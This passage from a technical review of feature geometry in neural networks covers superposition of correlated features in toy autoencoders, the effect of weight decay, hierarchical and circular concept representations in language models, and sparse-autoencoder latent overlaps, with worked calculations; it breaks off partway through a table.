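Prieto and colleagues also used UMAP to look for structure in the whole vocabulary. UMAP plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions, keeping near neighbours together as far as possible. In a model with 200 hidden dimensions, verbs, proper names and sports terms formed separate clusters. The science cluster contained smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were weaker in a model with 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay made them stronger again.

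The researchers found similar clusters with two other plotting methods, so the clusters aren't specific to UMAP. However, all of these methods can distort distances, and the plots don't show how large any inner product is. They show that related words are near neighbours, which is hard to explain if training minimises every overlap, but they don't measure how much the overlap improves reconstruction.

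Clustering doesn't require accurate reconstruction either, since words with R² below 0.3 still formed meaningful clusters. Prieto and colleagues suggest that the model learns which words tend to occur together and places rare words in the right region, even when it lacks the capacity to recover them individually. A direction in a sensible place therefore doesn't show that the model represents the corresponding feature.

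The researchers reproduced the main results on OpenWebText, a different corpus, where the days of the week also formed a circle. They found clusters and a circle of months in a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, which shows that the geometry doesn't depend on the autoencoder. But they trained this transformer to list the words that had appeared so far, which is another form of bag-of-words reconstruction, so the result doesn't show that ordinary next-word prediction would produce the same geometry.

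### Why the 2022 pairs behaved differently

Elhage and colleagues noticed that interference in their models tended to be positive rather than negative when the features in a set couldn't be orthogonal. But Prieto and colleagues argue that every principal component of the feature pairs in that 2022 work carries significant variance, so PCA with too few dimensions would place both features of a pair at the same point, and a decoder couldn't tell them apart.

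When two words always occur together, sharing a direction discards none of their total variance, because their values are either both 1 or both 0. The loss is 6 per cent for "December" and "Christmas", where one word sometimes appears without the other, and 13 per cent for a pair of features active on 5 per cent of inputs.

Each feature in the 2022 pairs was also correlated only with its partner, so a shared component could serve only two features. In text, a word is correlated with many others, to varying degrees. The twelve months can share two strong components, which allows far more constructive interference than separate pairs do.

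### How far the result reaches

When Prieto and colleagues used longer passages, each sample contained more active words, but fewer principal components were needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance, and a linear decoder reproduced more of the ReLU model's output. Samples of 20 records therefore favour constructive interference, and features that describe a single word or sentence may have less shared structure for a network to use.

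Prieto and colleagues say their model is intentionally simple and doesn't capture the full richness of language models. They list untied autoencoders, which use separate weights for reading and writing, as a direction for future work. Their own model uses the same weights for both, which may account for part of the overlap. In that model, "December" can contribute to the readout of "Christmas" only if the two feature directions overlap. With separate weights, the network could keep the feature directions orthogonal and still use the correlation, by including a little of "December" in the direction for reading "Christmas".

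In their survey, Shi and colleagues adopt the definitions of linear and non-linear superposition and conclude that co-active features may need separate directions or may support each other, depending on the data and the training objective. Prieto and colleagues show that both mechanisms can occur in one model, but they don't yet have a complete mathematical account of when each dominates.

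## What decides between separate, adjacent and merged directions

Elhage and colleagues described three ways a toy model can store features that occur together, depending on how much room it has. With enough room, training puts the features at right angles. With less, it puts them side by side, with positive overlap. With less still, it merges them, and the layer keeps only their principal component. For two features a and b, this is (a + b)/√2, and the layer loses the difference, (a − b)/√2.

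Prieto and colleagues mostly report features that lie side by side or share directions. This fits the same ranking, so the two views differ mainly in how far down the ranking a realistic network has to go. That depends on the layer's width, how often the features are active, how closely their values agree, and whether training penalises large weights.

### Three pairs in a plane

Elhage and colleagues observed the lower part of the ranking in a model with two hidden dimensions and three correlated pairs of features. They varied the density p, the fraction of inputs on which a given pair is active. As before, the two values in a pair are independent.

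| Density p (approximate) | Arrangement after training |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 | Hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | One pair merged |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | Two pairs merged |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | All three pairs merged |
| Above 0.5 | Equivalent to PCA |

Six independent features would not form a hexagon in this model, so the shape comes from the correlations. But some of the merging may be accidental, because models with two hidden dimensions are hard to train. In another run with three pairs, the researchers attributed a merged pair to failed optimisation.

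A short calculation shows why the hexagon is cheaper when features are rare. Suppose that exactly one pair is active, with values u and v, that all biases are zero, and that every direction has squared length c. Neighbours in a regular hexagon are 60 degrees apart, so their inner product is c/2. The pair's readouts are c(u + v/2) and c(v + u/2). One absent neighbour also picks up c|u − v|/2, and the ReLU sets the other absent features to zero. Averaged over u and v, the squared error is

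2/3 − 11c/6 + 11c²/8.

This is smallest at c = 2/3, where it equals 1/18.

At that length, the readout of the first feature is 2u/3 + v/3. The feature's own signal is too small by a third, and its partner makes up the difference on average. So constructive interference already occurs in the 2022 data, even though the values in a pair are independent.

The same assumptions give the cost of the alternatives:

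| Arrangement of three pairs in two dimensions | Average error with one active pair |
|---|---|
| Hexagon, members side by side | 1/18 (0.056) |
| Each pair merged, three directions 120 degrees apart | 1/12 (0.083) |
| Two pairs at right angles, third pair dropped | 2/9 (0.222) |
| Hexagon, members opposite each other | 5/12 (0.417) |

As the density rises, more inputs contain several active pairs. Of the inputs with any active pair, about 5 per cent have more than one at p = 0.05, and 27 per cent do at p = 0.25. Merged pairs handle these inputs better. If two pairs are active and all four values equal t, the hexagon outputs zero for two of the features, for a squared error of 2t². The merged arrangement outputs t/2 for all four, for an error of t². This explains the direction of the change in the experiment, but it doesn't predict the exact densities at which pairs merge.

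### The price of merging

With two pairs in two dimensions, there is room for full separation, and the comparison becomes simple enough to solve. Separated pairs have an expected loss of 2p²/3, as calculated earlier. To merge them instead, give both members of the first pair the direction e1/√2 and both members of the second pair e2/√2. When a pair is active with values u and v, both of its readouts are (u + v)/2. Each is wrong by half the difference between the values, so the squared error is

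2 · ((u − v)/2)² = (u − v)²/2.

A uniform value between 0 and 1 has variance 1/12. The difference between two independent values has twice that variance, 1/6, so the error averages 1/12 per active pair. The two pairs together cost 2 · p/12 = p/6. Merging is cheaper when

p/6 < 2p²/3, or p > 1/4.

Separation loses information only when both pairs are active, which happens on a fraction p² of inputs, while merging loses a little whenever either pair is active. Separation is therefore better for rare features and merging for common ones.

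This calculation compares only two arrangements, with zero bias, but the crossover is fairly robust. Given only the sum u + v, the best guess for either value is half the sum, so no bias or decoder can improve the merged readouts. Adjusting the lengths and biases of the antipodal pairs lowers their loss by less than 2 per cent at p = 1/4.

Now let the two values in a pair have correlation ρ on the inputs where they are active. The variance of their difference falls to (1 − ρ)/6, and the total cost of merging falls to p(1 − ρ)/6. The cost of separation stays the same, because each axis holds features from different pairs, whose values are still independent. The crossover becomes

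p = (1 − ρ)/4.

Merging is better above a density of 5 per cent when the correlation ρ is 0.8, and above 1.25 per cent when ρ is 0.95. If the two values are always equal, merging loses no information. The 2022 toy data have ρ = 0, and only a negative correlation would be less favourable to merging. For nearly redundant features, such as the apparent sizes of an animal's two eyes, a second dimension would store almost no new information.

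That conclusion depends on the loss. Ignoring a small difference between the eyes adds little to squared error, but a network trained to detect which way the animal is facing may need that difference. Training would then favor keeping two directions that reconstruction alone would merge.

### Words instead of values

Words in a bag of words have no sizes, so the cost of merging comes entirely from passages that contain one word without the other. Suppose that a fraction p of passages contain at least one word of a pair, and that a fraction q of those contain only one. As with "December" and "Christmas" earlier, a merged pair has a squared error of 0.5 in such a passage, so two pairs cost pq in total. Separated pairs lose both words on an axis whenever the two unrelated words on it appear together, at a cost of 2 each time. Each word appears in a fraction p(1 − q/2) of passages, so the total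 is p²(2 − q)². Merging is cheaper when

p > q/(2 − q)².

For "December" and "Christmas", p is 5 per cent and q is 20 per cent. The threshold is 6.2 per cent, so separate directions would be slightly better if the layer had two dimensions for two such pairs. If only 10 per cent of the relevant passages contained one word alone, the threshold would be 2.8 per cent and merging would be better. A shared direction is favoured only if one word makes the other nearly certain or the layer has less space than in this example, so frequent co-occurrence alone isn't enough.

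### Variance and the readout

In both calculations, the cost of merging a pair is the variance of (a − b)/√2, the component that the layer drops. Shi and colleagues give the general version for linear readouts of features with mean zero. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the features, and let M be the table of inner products between the reading directions and the feature directions. The expected squared error is

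tr((M − I) Σ (M − I)ᵀ),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. In the toy autoencoder, M is the overlap matrix. An entry of M that differs from the identity adds to the error only if the features vary in the direction concerned. If two features never differ, Σ has no variance in the direction of their difference, and merging them leaves the error at zero. With uncorrelated features of equal variance, Σ is a multiple of the identity, and every overlap adds to the error.

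The formula also shows why correlation alone doesn't determine how the directions are arranged. Shi and colleagues cite a calculation that Tom McGrath contributed to the 2022 paper, for two features that share one dimension in a model without a bias. Even if the features are independent, their directions can align when both are important and active often enough.

The assumptions above give an approximate density threshold for merging two independent features. If each has density p, the loss is p/3 − p²/4 for merging and p²/3 for an antipodal pair, so merging has the lower loss when p > 4/7. If the features always occur together, the losses are p/12 and p/3, so merging is better at every density. Two aligned directions in a trained network therefore don't prove that their features are correlated, at least when the features are common.

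Shi and colleagues also review an explicit rule for when features share dimensions, from a model with a quadratic loss. The rule depends on each feature's kurtosis, a measure of how much of its variation comes from rare, large values. Sharing can help only if the kurtosis exceeds 3, the value for a normal distribution. The rule assumes independent features, so it doesn't determine how a set of correlated features should divide its dimensions.

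### Widening the layer

Prieto and colleagues tested the effect of layer width directly by training autoencoders of different widths on the same 12 circularly correlated features. To generate a sample, they picked a month, shifted it slightly at random, and turned on each feature with a probability that fell with its distance around the calendar. They found antipodal pairs in layers with six to ten dimensions.

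Below six hidden dimensions, the ReLU model instead arranged the features in a circle, like the linear model. At 12 dimensions, it gave every feature its own orthogonal direction. The linear model continued to follow the principal components as it widened. For data with a figure-of-eight or spherical pattern, the two kinds of model also had similar overlap matrices in two and three dimensions and different ones in wider layers.

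Antipodal pairs work well for opposite months because the two months rarely occur together, even though neither is sparse. With the settings that Prieto and colleagues list for their synthetic data, each month is active in about 36 per cent of samples, but months on opposite sides of the year are both active in only about 0.5 per cent, compared with 13 per cent if they were independent. With six dimensions, a ReLU model can give each pair its own dimension, with a total expected squared error of about 0.06 per sample. A linear model with six dimensions, such as PCA, has an error of at least 0.46, because each of the six components that it drops carries some variance.

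This experiment is consistent with both accounts of the geometry. Neighbouring months overlap positively when the layer is narrow, and opposite months share an axis when it is wider. The correlations in the data are the same in both cases, so any description of how networks represent correlated features must include the layer's width.

Real text adds unequal frequencies. In the bag-of-words models, Prieto and colleagues compared the 12 months with the first ten Roman numerals. For each group, they took its block of the overlap matrix and calculated the square root of the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries, which is zero if the group is orthogonal. Both groups were in order and overlapped in narrow layers. As the layers became wider, the months approached orthogonality first, while the numerals still had an ordered structure. (One caption in the paper's appendix suggests the opposite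 order, but the main text and the main figure's caption agree on this one.)

A weakness of the score is that it depends on the lengths of the directions as well as the angles between them. A group of very short directions has a low score even if they all point the same way. Using cosines would separate the effect of angle from the effect of length.

Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference partly to frequency, since months occur more often than Roman numerals. When frequencies are unequal, a frequent word contributes more to the total error than a rare one, so using a new dimension for the frequent word reduces the error more. This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which common features merged, because that calculation assumed equally common features and a fixed width, so higher density meant more collisions everywhere. Higher frequency can therefore push a whole layer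 towards merging, even though any extra dimensions would still go first to the layer's most frequent features.

The clusters of related words also faded as the layer widened, but they returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. So weight decay, as well as width, affects whether a layer behaves as if it were short of space.

### Why weight decay favours sharing

Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared entries of W, which equals the sum of the squared lengths of the feature directions. Prieto and colleagues compare this sum for the two ways of handling interference. If the model filters interference with the ReLU, each feature has to supply its own signal, so its direction needs a length of about one, and the total for d features is about d. If the model instead projects the data onto its m leading components, the total is only m, because the sum equals the trace of WᵀW, which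 then has m eigenvalues equal to one and the rest equal to zero.

With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the totals are 10,000 and 200. Correlated features can share one strong signal, while each separate feature needs its own.

However, the two totals correspond to different levels of accuracy. The filtering solution is supposed to reconstruct every feature, while the projection loses whatever lies outside its m components. A model without weight decay may also leave out many features, as the 800-dimensional model did with more than half of its vocabulary, so its total can be well below d. The argument is a good reason to expect more sharing under weight decay, but we can't use it to estimate how much more.

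The example with two pairs shows how the penalty changes the balance. The four separated directions have a total squared length of 4, and the four merged ones have a total of 2. If the penalty is λ times this total, merging saves 2λ, and it is cheaper when

p/6 + 2λ < 2p²/3 + 4λ.

Without a penalty, merging wins only above p = 1/4. With λ = 0.001, it wins above about 24 per cent and also below about 1 per cent. If λ is greater than 1/192, or about 0.005, it wins at every density. (For extremely rare features, dropping them altogether is cheaper still.)

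The new region at low densities matters most for language, where most words are rare. A rare feature contributes so little to the error that giving it a full-length direction of its own would add more to the penalty than it would remove from the error, but sharing a direction with other features may still reduce the total. This could help explain why weight decay strengthens the clusters.

Image classifiers also provide evidence that weight decay can make a wide layer behave like a narrow one. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained vision transformers with 384-dimensional layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The number of principal components needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance in the representation fell from 29 at a weight decay of 0.1 to six at 2.0. Ten equally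 separated class directions need nine dimensions, so at the highest setting the network had compressed the classes further than the labels required.

### Does the same arrangement return?

If the statistics of the data decide which features overlap, separate training runs should reach similar arrangements. Stevinson and colleagues tested this in a small artificial classifier. Four of the five researchers behind the bag-of-words study did this work, so it isn't fully independent, but the task is different. Each number in an input counts as evidence for one of k classes, and the network has to name the class with the largest total. The evidence passes through a layer with m dimensions, fewer than k, so the class directions have to overlap.

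The researchers used three kinds of data. In the uncorrelated data, each piece of evidence appears independently of the others. In the paired data, each piece of evidence for one class always appears with a piece for a partner class. In the globally correlated data, the classes form a ring, and evidence for neighbouring classes tends to appear together.

For each condition, they trained ten models from different random starting points. They listed the cosines between all pairs of class directions in each model, then calculated the correlation between every two models' lists. A correlation of 1 means that the same classes overlap to the same relative degree in both models. Rotating all of a model's directions together doesn't change the correlation.

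| Data | 6 classes, 2 dimensions | 30 classes, 10 dimensions | 90 classes, 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Paired | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Global | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

With six classes, Stevinson and colleagues found that correlations determined more of the arrangement with each successive condition. The two classes in each pair ended up at right angles, as in the 2022 experiments, but the angles between different pairs varied from run to run. Global correlations fixed the order of the classes around the ring, and the arrangement varied little between runs.

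The effect of pairing is much weaker in the larger models, at 0.25 or 0.26 against a baseline of 0.17. This is expected if a pairing fixes only the angle between the two partners, since 3 of the 15 angles between six classes are within a pair, but only 15 of the 435 angles between 30 classes are. Global correlations involve every class, so they still determine most of the arrangement in larger models. Text resembles the global condition more than the paired one, because a word co-occurs to some degree with many others.

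A high score shows that an arrangement recurs but does not identify the arrangement. Models that always put co-occurring classes at right angles could score as highly as models that always put them side by side. The scores therefore support the idea, common to both views, that data statistics determine the geometry, but they are not evidence for one view over the other.

Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the output of the image classifiers and compared the class directions in the same way. For CIFAR-10, the agreement between runs was 0.99 with two dimensions and 0.80 with ten. Similar classes, such as cats and dogs, had directions close together. Each picture has only one label, so co-occurrence of labels can't explain this closeness. The researchers attribute it to correlations in the representation that reaches the narrow layer, and to the classes that the network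 tends to confuse.

They checked this explanation with a network that was pretrained on millions of other images and made almost no mistakes on CIFAR-10. Its class directions were about equally spaced, and their order varied at random between runs.

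## Tests with named concepts in trained language models

Researchers can't calculate a trained language model's overlap matrix directly because they don't have a list of its features. Instead, they can choose familiar concepts such as "animal" and "mammal", estimate a vector for each, and measure the angles between the vectors. Hierarchies of concepts are useful because they guarantee co-occurrence. For example, every word for a mammal is also a word for an animal.

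### Parents and children

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied the last step of a language model, where it chooses the next token (a word or part of a word). The model turns the text so far into a vector h. It also has a fixed vector g for every token in its vocabulary, called the token's unembedding vector. For two tokens, say "dog" and "eagle", the probabilities satisfy

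log [P(dog) / P(eagle)] = ⟨h, g_dog − g_eagle⟩.

Suppose we add a vector v_animal to h. If it represents "animal" and nothing else, it should make animal words more likely without favouring dogs over eagles. The sum changes the log ratio above by ⟨v_animal, g_dog − g_eagle⟩, so v_animal must have the same inner product with every animal word. From this requirement, Park and colleagues derive that

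⟨v_animal, v_mammal − v_animal⟩ = 0.

The parent is therefore orthogonal to the difference between child and parent. It isn't orthogonal to the child, because the equation implies that ⟨v_mammal, v_animal⟩ = ‖v_animal‖², which is positive.

Three vectors in a plane satisfy the prediction: (1, 0) for "animal", (1, 0.8) for "mammal" and (1, −0.8) for "bird". Their inner products depend on whether we use the whole vectors or only what each child adds to its parent:

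| Pair | Whole vectors | "Animal" and the parts added to it |
|---|---|---|
| Animal and mammal | 1 | 0 |
| Animal and bird | 1 | 0 |
| Mammal and bird | 0.36 | −0.64 |

The whole vectors all overlap positively. The added parts are orthogonal for co-occurring features and point in opposite directions for mutually exclusive features, as in the 2022 toy models. If a feature direction is what the feature adds to the activation, the last column gives the right comparison. A mammal word has both the "animal" and "mammal" features, so using the whole vector for "mammal" would count the animal part twice. On this reading, the prediction agrees with the view that co-occurring features have separate directions.

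### Siblings and levels

Concepts that share a parent, such as "mammal", "bird" and "fish", usually exclude each other. Park and colleagues assume that the model can make any one of them more likely without changing the relative probabilities of the others. If the three vectors lie on one line, no direction can do this, because any direction that leaves the balance between mammals and birds unchanged also leaves the balance between them and fish unchanged. If the vectors form a triangle, a suitable direction exists. In general, the vectors for k siblings form a simplex with k corners, which is a polytope such as a triangle or a tetrahedron. The corners need not be evenly spaced, and Prieto and colleagues point out that these shapes differ from the regular polytopes in the toy models.

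Siblings can still have negative overlap after we subtract their parent's vector. If that vector is the average of the k children's vectors, the remainders sum to zero. If the remainders also have equal length, their pairwise cosines average −1/(k − 1), which is −1 for two siblings and about −0.11 for ten.

Costa and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, turned the parent–child result into a general condition, which they used to design a sparse autoencoder. A set of concept directions D_i is conditionally orthogonal if

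⟨D_i, D_j⟩ = 0 whenever concepts i and j are at different levels of the hierarchy.

Conditional orthogonality allows any overlap between concepts at the same level. A local almost-orthogonal basis requires small overlaps between all features that occur together, whatever their levels. The two conditions agree on a chain such as organism, animal and dog, which has one concept per level. They differ for a passage about a dog under a tree. If "dog" and "tree" are at the same level, conditional orthogonality allows any overlap between them, even though both are active.

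Costa and colleagues describe their definition as a paraphrase of Park and colleagues' definition, but the two aren't equivalent. The whole vectors for "animal" and "mammal" above satisfy Park and colleagues' equation but violate conditional orthogonality, which the added parts satisfy.

### What the measurements found

Park and colleagues tested their prediction on Gemma-2B, an open model from Google with 2,048 dimensions, and on Meta's LLaMA-3-8B. They took their concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words into nested categories. In Gemma's vocabulary, 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts had at least 50 words each. For each concept, they estimated a vector that has nearly the same inner product with all of the concept's words and separates them from the rest of the vocabulary.

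Park and colleagues measured angles after whitening the token vectors. Whitening subtracts the average vector and rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. They justify this step with their earlier theory, in which concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and gender, should be orthogonal.

The cosine between a parent and the child–parent difference was close to zero for most concepts, and the results for LLaMA-3-8B were similar. The researchers also estimated each concept vector from 70 per cent of the concept's words. The remaining words had projections near the predicted value of 1, and random words had projections near 0.

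They also calculated the effect of adding the difference between the "animal" and "plant" vectors to h. The log ratio between animal and plant words rose by 5.13 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 170, while the log ratio between reptile and mammal words changed by only −0.06 on average. The second change had a standard deviation of 1.22, however, so the odds between a particular reptile word and a particular mammal word often changed by a factor of three or more. This isn't independent evidence either, because the change is an inner product between the added vector and the token vectors, and the researchers had estimated the concept vectors from the full sets of words.

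### Does whitening create the orthogonality?

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the same geometry would appear for almost any concepts. They repeated the analysis with invented categories, each containing about 100 unrelated objects, and again found orthogonal directions and simplices. The same structures appeared even when they replaced Gemma's token vectors with random ones, which is a serious problem for the original interpretation. "Joy" and "sadness" also looked orthogonal, although the researchers expected opposites to have negative overlap. That expectation is open to doubt, since opposites often appear in similar sentences.

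The reason is easiest to see with six tokens, a to f, whose whitened vectors are orthogonal and have length one. Let an arbitrary parent concept contain a, b and c, and let its child contain only a. If each concept's vector is the average of its tokens, then

⟨v_parent, v_child − v_parent⟩ = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

The orthogonality comes from the child's words being a subset of the parent's, whatever the words mean. (Golechha and colleagues add the token vectors instead of averaging them, which would give −2, but their point holds for averages.) Gemma has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make all the token vectors orthogonal. But random vectors in 2,048 dimensions have a typical cosine of only 0.022, so the argument still holds approximately.

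Simplices are even easier to obtain. Any k vectors form one unless they lie in a space of fewer than k − 1 dimensions, which is very unlikely for a few vectors in 2,048 dimensions.

Park and colleagues report controls relevant to this objection. The parent–child orthogonality remained when they shuffled the token vectors among the words, and they acknowledge that words shared by parent and child can produce it. They then estimated each concept from a separate random 70 per cent of its words, so that the child's sample was no longer a subset of the parent's. The cosines stayed near zero for the real vectors but became clearly negative for the shuffled ones (the paper gives −0.2 as an example).

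Orthogonal tokens would give a negative value. If a child has half of its parent's words and each concept's vector is the average of its sample, the expected cosine is about −0.24. Real animal words don't show this effect because they share a component, so different samples of them have similar averages. The control therefore shows that words in a category, unlike random vectors, share a direction.

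It gives less support to the orthogonality itself. Suppose a parent's words divide completely among its children and each vector is a plain average of its words' vectors. The parent's vector is then the average of its children's vectors, weighted by number of words, so the child–parent differences with the same weights sum to zero, as do their inner products with the parent. An individual child's inner product can still differ from zero, but an average near zero would follow from arithmetic. Park and colleagues used a more elaborate estimator, which they describe as similar to the average.

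Another control replaced each parent with a random concept and gave cosines far from zero. Orthogonality between unrelated concepts would also produce this result, because the cosine between v − r and r is −0.71 when v and r are orthogonal vectors of equal length. The control shows that a child overlaps more with its parent than with a random concept, but shared words alone would ensure that.

The similarity between siblings is more informative because shared words can't explain it. Vectors for sibling concepts such as "mammal" and "bird" had substantial positive cosines in Gemma, and shuffling reduced those cosines almost to zero even though it leaves the word lists unchanged.

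When Park and colleagues repeated the parent–child test without whitening, the cosines were no longer close to zero. The overlap matrix in the toy models uses the ordinary inner product, so by that measure the predicted orthogonality fails in Gemma. The whitening method also applies only to the final layer and to single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) extended the study of hierarchies to intermediate layers and to multi-token names, such as "Babe Ruth". However, it studies how a model encodes membership in a category, and a linear encoding of membership doesn't require orthogonality.

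### The same pattern from word counts

Shared directions within a category could come from the statistics of text. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) starts from word2vec, an older method that gives each word a vector based on the words near it. In its theory, the inner product of two word vectors equals a measure of how much more often the words appear together than chance would predict, so words that tend to occur together have overlapping vectors.

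They found that this measure falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in WordNet. For a small tree of organisms, they fitted

f(s) = 1.967 · e^(−1.235 s),

where s is the number of steps. This implies a cosine of 0.29 between a word and its parent and 0.08 between siblings. Nava and Wyart prove that, with such a kernel on a regular tree, the leading principal components separate broad branches before narrow ones, for example animals from plants before birds from fish.

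Nava and Wyart tested the theory on many groups of 15 words, each arranged in a binary tree. The leading components of Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors matched the theory much better than when the words were shuffled, with or without whitening. Nava and Wyart then repeated Park and colleagues' parent–child test on vectors built only from the fitted formula. The cosines were again close to but not exactly zero, and random parents again gave very different values.

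A model therefore doesn't need a special mechanism for hierarchies to produce the parent–child result. The same word statistics produce both near-orthogonal differences between averaged concepts and positive overlap between individual words. This fits the account by Prieto and colleagues, but Nava and Wyart use "co-occurrence" differently, to mean that words appear near each other. Only one token can come next at any position, so overlapping unembedding vectors don't show that two features active in the same hidden activation overlap.

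### Days and months in a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence from hidden activations. It grouped sparse-autoencoder latents with similar decoder directions and rebuilt the activations from each group alone. In GPT-2-small, this produced circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, all in order. In Mistral 7B, it produced circles for days and months. If the seven days had orthogonal directions of equal length, every pair would be equally far apart, and no such order would appear.

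The circle usually lay in the second and third principal components. The first component measured how strongly the whole group was active, so Engels and colleagues describe the overall shape as a cone. All the days share the cone's axis, which adds positive overlap between them.

To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave the models 49 prompts about days, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 about months, such as "Four months from January is".

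| Model | Days correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

They then changed the hidden activations of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, one layer at a time. They moved the activation to the point on the circle for a different day or month and replaced everything outside the plane of the circle with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day or month. The plane therefore carries most of the information the models use for this task.

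Grouping the latents had already produced such a plane without any day labels. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, intervening in that plane had a somewhat weaker effect than intervening in a plane fitted to the task. The average difference between the scores of the original and the new answer was −2.01 for the unlabelled plane and −2.58 for the fitted one (more negative means a stronger effect). But the unlabelled plane still worked in layer 6, with a value of −2.32, while the fitted layer-8 plane had almost no effect there. This makes it less likely that the circle is a product of fitting a plane to seven known labels.

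The online article *Feature Manifolds* reports that Modell and colleagues (2025) recovered the weekday feature and found a similar two-dimensional arrangement for the names of colours. The language models in the tests of hierarchies and circles are small by current standards, so it's uncertain how far the results apply to larger models. Even Nava and Wyart's 2026 study uses Gemma 2B, which dates from 2024.

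### Separate features or one quantity?

The circle has two possible interpretations. In one, each day is a separate feature, and the seven feature directions overlap. In the other, the model stores an angle θ as two features, cos θ and sin θ, and the days are seven points in the plane of those features. The two features can have orthogonal directions, so the circle needn't involve superposition.

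An angle is useful for calendar arithmetic because the sum of two angles follows from their sines and cosines:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,
sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.

If α stands for Monday and β for two days, these equations give Wednesday.

Prieto and colleagues call the two possibilities presence-coding and value-coding. A representation contains a presence-coding feature if a linear classifier can detect whether some property is present, such as the word being "Monday". It contains a value-coding feature if a weighted sum of the activations, plus a constant, approximates a number, such as a coordinate or the cosine of an angle. They expect presence-coding features to have geometric structure only when the features are correlated and space is limited. Value-coding features produce structure even when neither condition holds.

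The researchers demonstrated value-coding with a network that learned the relative positions of the 1,000 most populous US cities, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities were correlated. A linear readout of the coordinates, fitted on some of the cities, placed the others correctly on the map, with an R² of 0.98. The network's accuracy fell from 98 to 93 per cent when the researchers kept only the two coordinate directions and replaced the other dimensions with their averages, and to 22 per cent when they removed the coordinates instead.

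The modular-addition network described earlier is another example, since it relies on sines and cosines. But Prieto and colleagues built both networks for tasks that require these quantities, so the experiments show that value-coding can occur but not how often language models use it.

Prieto and colleagues compared the geometry of the months with their pattern of co-occurrence. The same comparison distinguishes the two interpretations for their cities and whole numbers, which have no such pattern. It doesn't show which interpretation is right for the months, because neighbouring months occur together more often in text and also have neighbouring angles. The same problem arises for maps, since Nava and Wyart cite earlier work in which co-occurrence counts alone predict a map of cities.

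GPT-2 provides some evidence that a circle can form without being useful for calendar arithmetic. It has circles for days and months, but it does about as well on the arithmetic prompts as random guessing would (7 of 49 for days and 12 of 144 for months). Its circles may serve some other purpose, but text statistics are enough to explain them. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles for arithmetic. A circle could therefore begin as an arrangement of correlated features, and a model could later use positions on it as angles.

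Engels and colleagues also tested whether Mistral 7B represents times between days. The phrase "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. This would happen if the model represented the day as an angle, but also if it used a weighted sum of separate features for the two days, since mostly "Monday" with a little "Tuesday" also lies between them. A more decisive test would use concepts whose numerical order differs from their pattern of co-occurrence, so that the two interpretations imply different shapes.

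## Tests with learned feature dictionaries

Tests with named concepts cover only the features that researchers think to look for. Sparse autoencoders avoid this limit because they learn their own directions. If co-occurring features form a local almost-orthogonal basis and latents match features, then latents that are active together should have cosines near zero, or at least smaller than those of other pairs.

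### Latents that are active together

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) measured these cosines in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They ran ten-token prompts through the smallest GPT-2 model and used an existing SAE to decompose 2,000 activations from layer 1, near the start of the network. Each activation had about 21 active latents on average, and the average cosine between two of them was about 0.29. The distribution of cosines had a distinct peak at 0.

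This average is far above chance. For 21 random directions in 768 dimensions, the average over all 210 pairs would usually be within about 0.0025 of zero.

The peak at 0 means that many pairs in an active set are nearly orthogonal, so other pairs must overlap by much more than the average of 0.29. If half of the pairs had a cosine of exactly zero, the other half would average 0.58. The set as a whole is therefore not nearly orthogonal.

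The active latents also differ greatly in strength. The strongest accounts for about 49 per cent of the total latent activation and the second strongest for about 10 per cent. The other latents' cosines with the strongest are mostly positive and average 0.18. If the percentages are shares of the summed activations and cosines are unrelated to strength, the strongest latent adds 0.49 × 0.18 = 0.088 to a plain inner product with another latent's direction. That latent's own signal averages 0.51/20 = 0.026. The inner product for a weak latent would therefore mostly measure the strongest one. SAEs can avoid this because their encoders have separate weights for reading.

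Giglemiani and colleagues don't report the cosines between latents that are not active together, a comparison needed to support the claim. A shared component in the activations could raise the cosines of all frequently active latents. Activations from different prompts had an average cosine of 0.42 with each other, even after the researchers subtracted the SAE's constant term. Some of this similarity may come from position, since GPT-2 adds the same vector to every token at a given position and every activation came from the last token of a ten-token prompt. If every active latent had a cosine of 0.54 with one shared direction and were otherwise random, pairs would average 0.29 even if co-occurring features had no special relation.

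Giglemiani and colleagues also tested whether the overlap affects the network's computation. They moved a real activation towards a target in 100 steps and recorded the step at which the final layer's activation changed fastest. The targets included real activations from other prompts and synthetic activations built from latents. The researchers compared the distribution of recorded steps for each other kind of target with the distribution for real activations, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and it is 0 when they are identical.

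| Target | Gap with steps of fixed length | Gap with steps scaled to the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random points with the mean and covariance of real activations | 0.44 | 0.62 |
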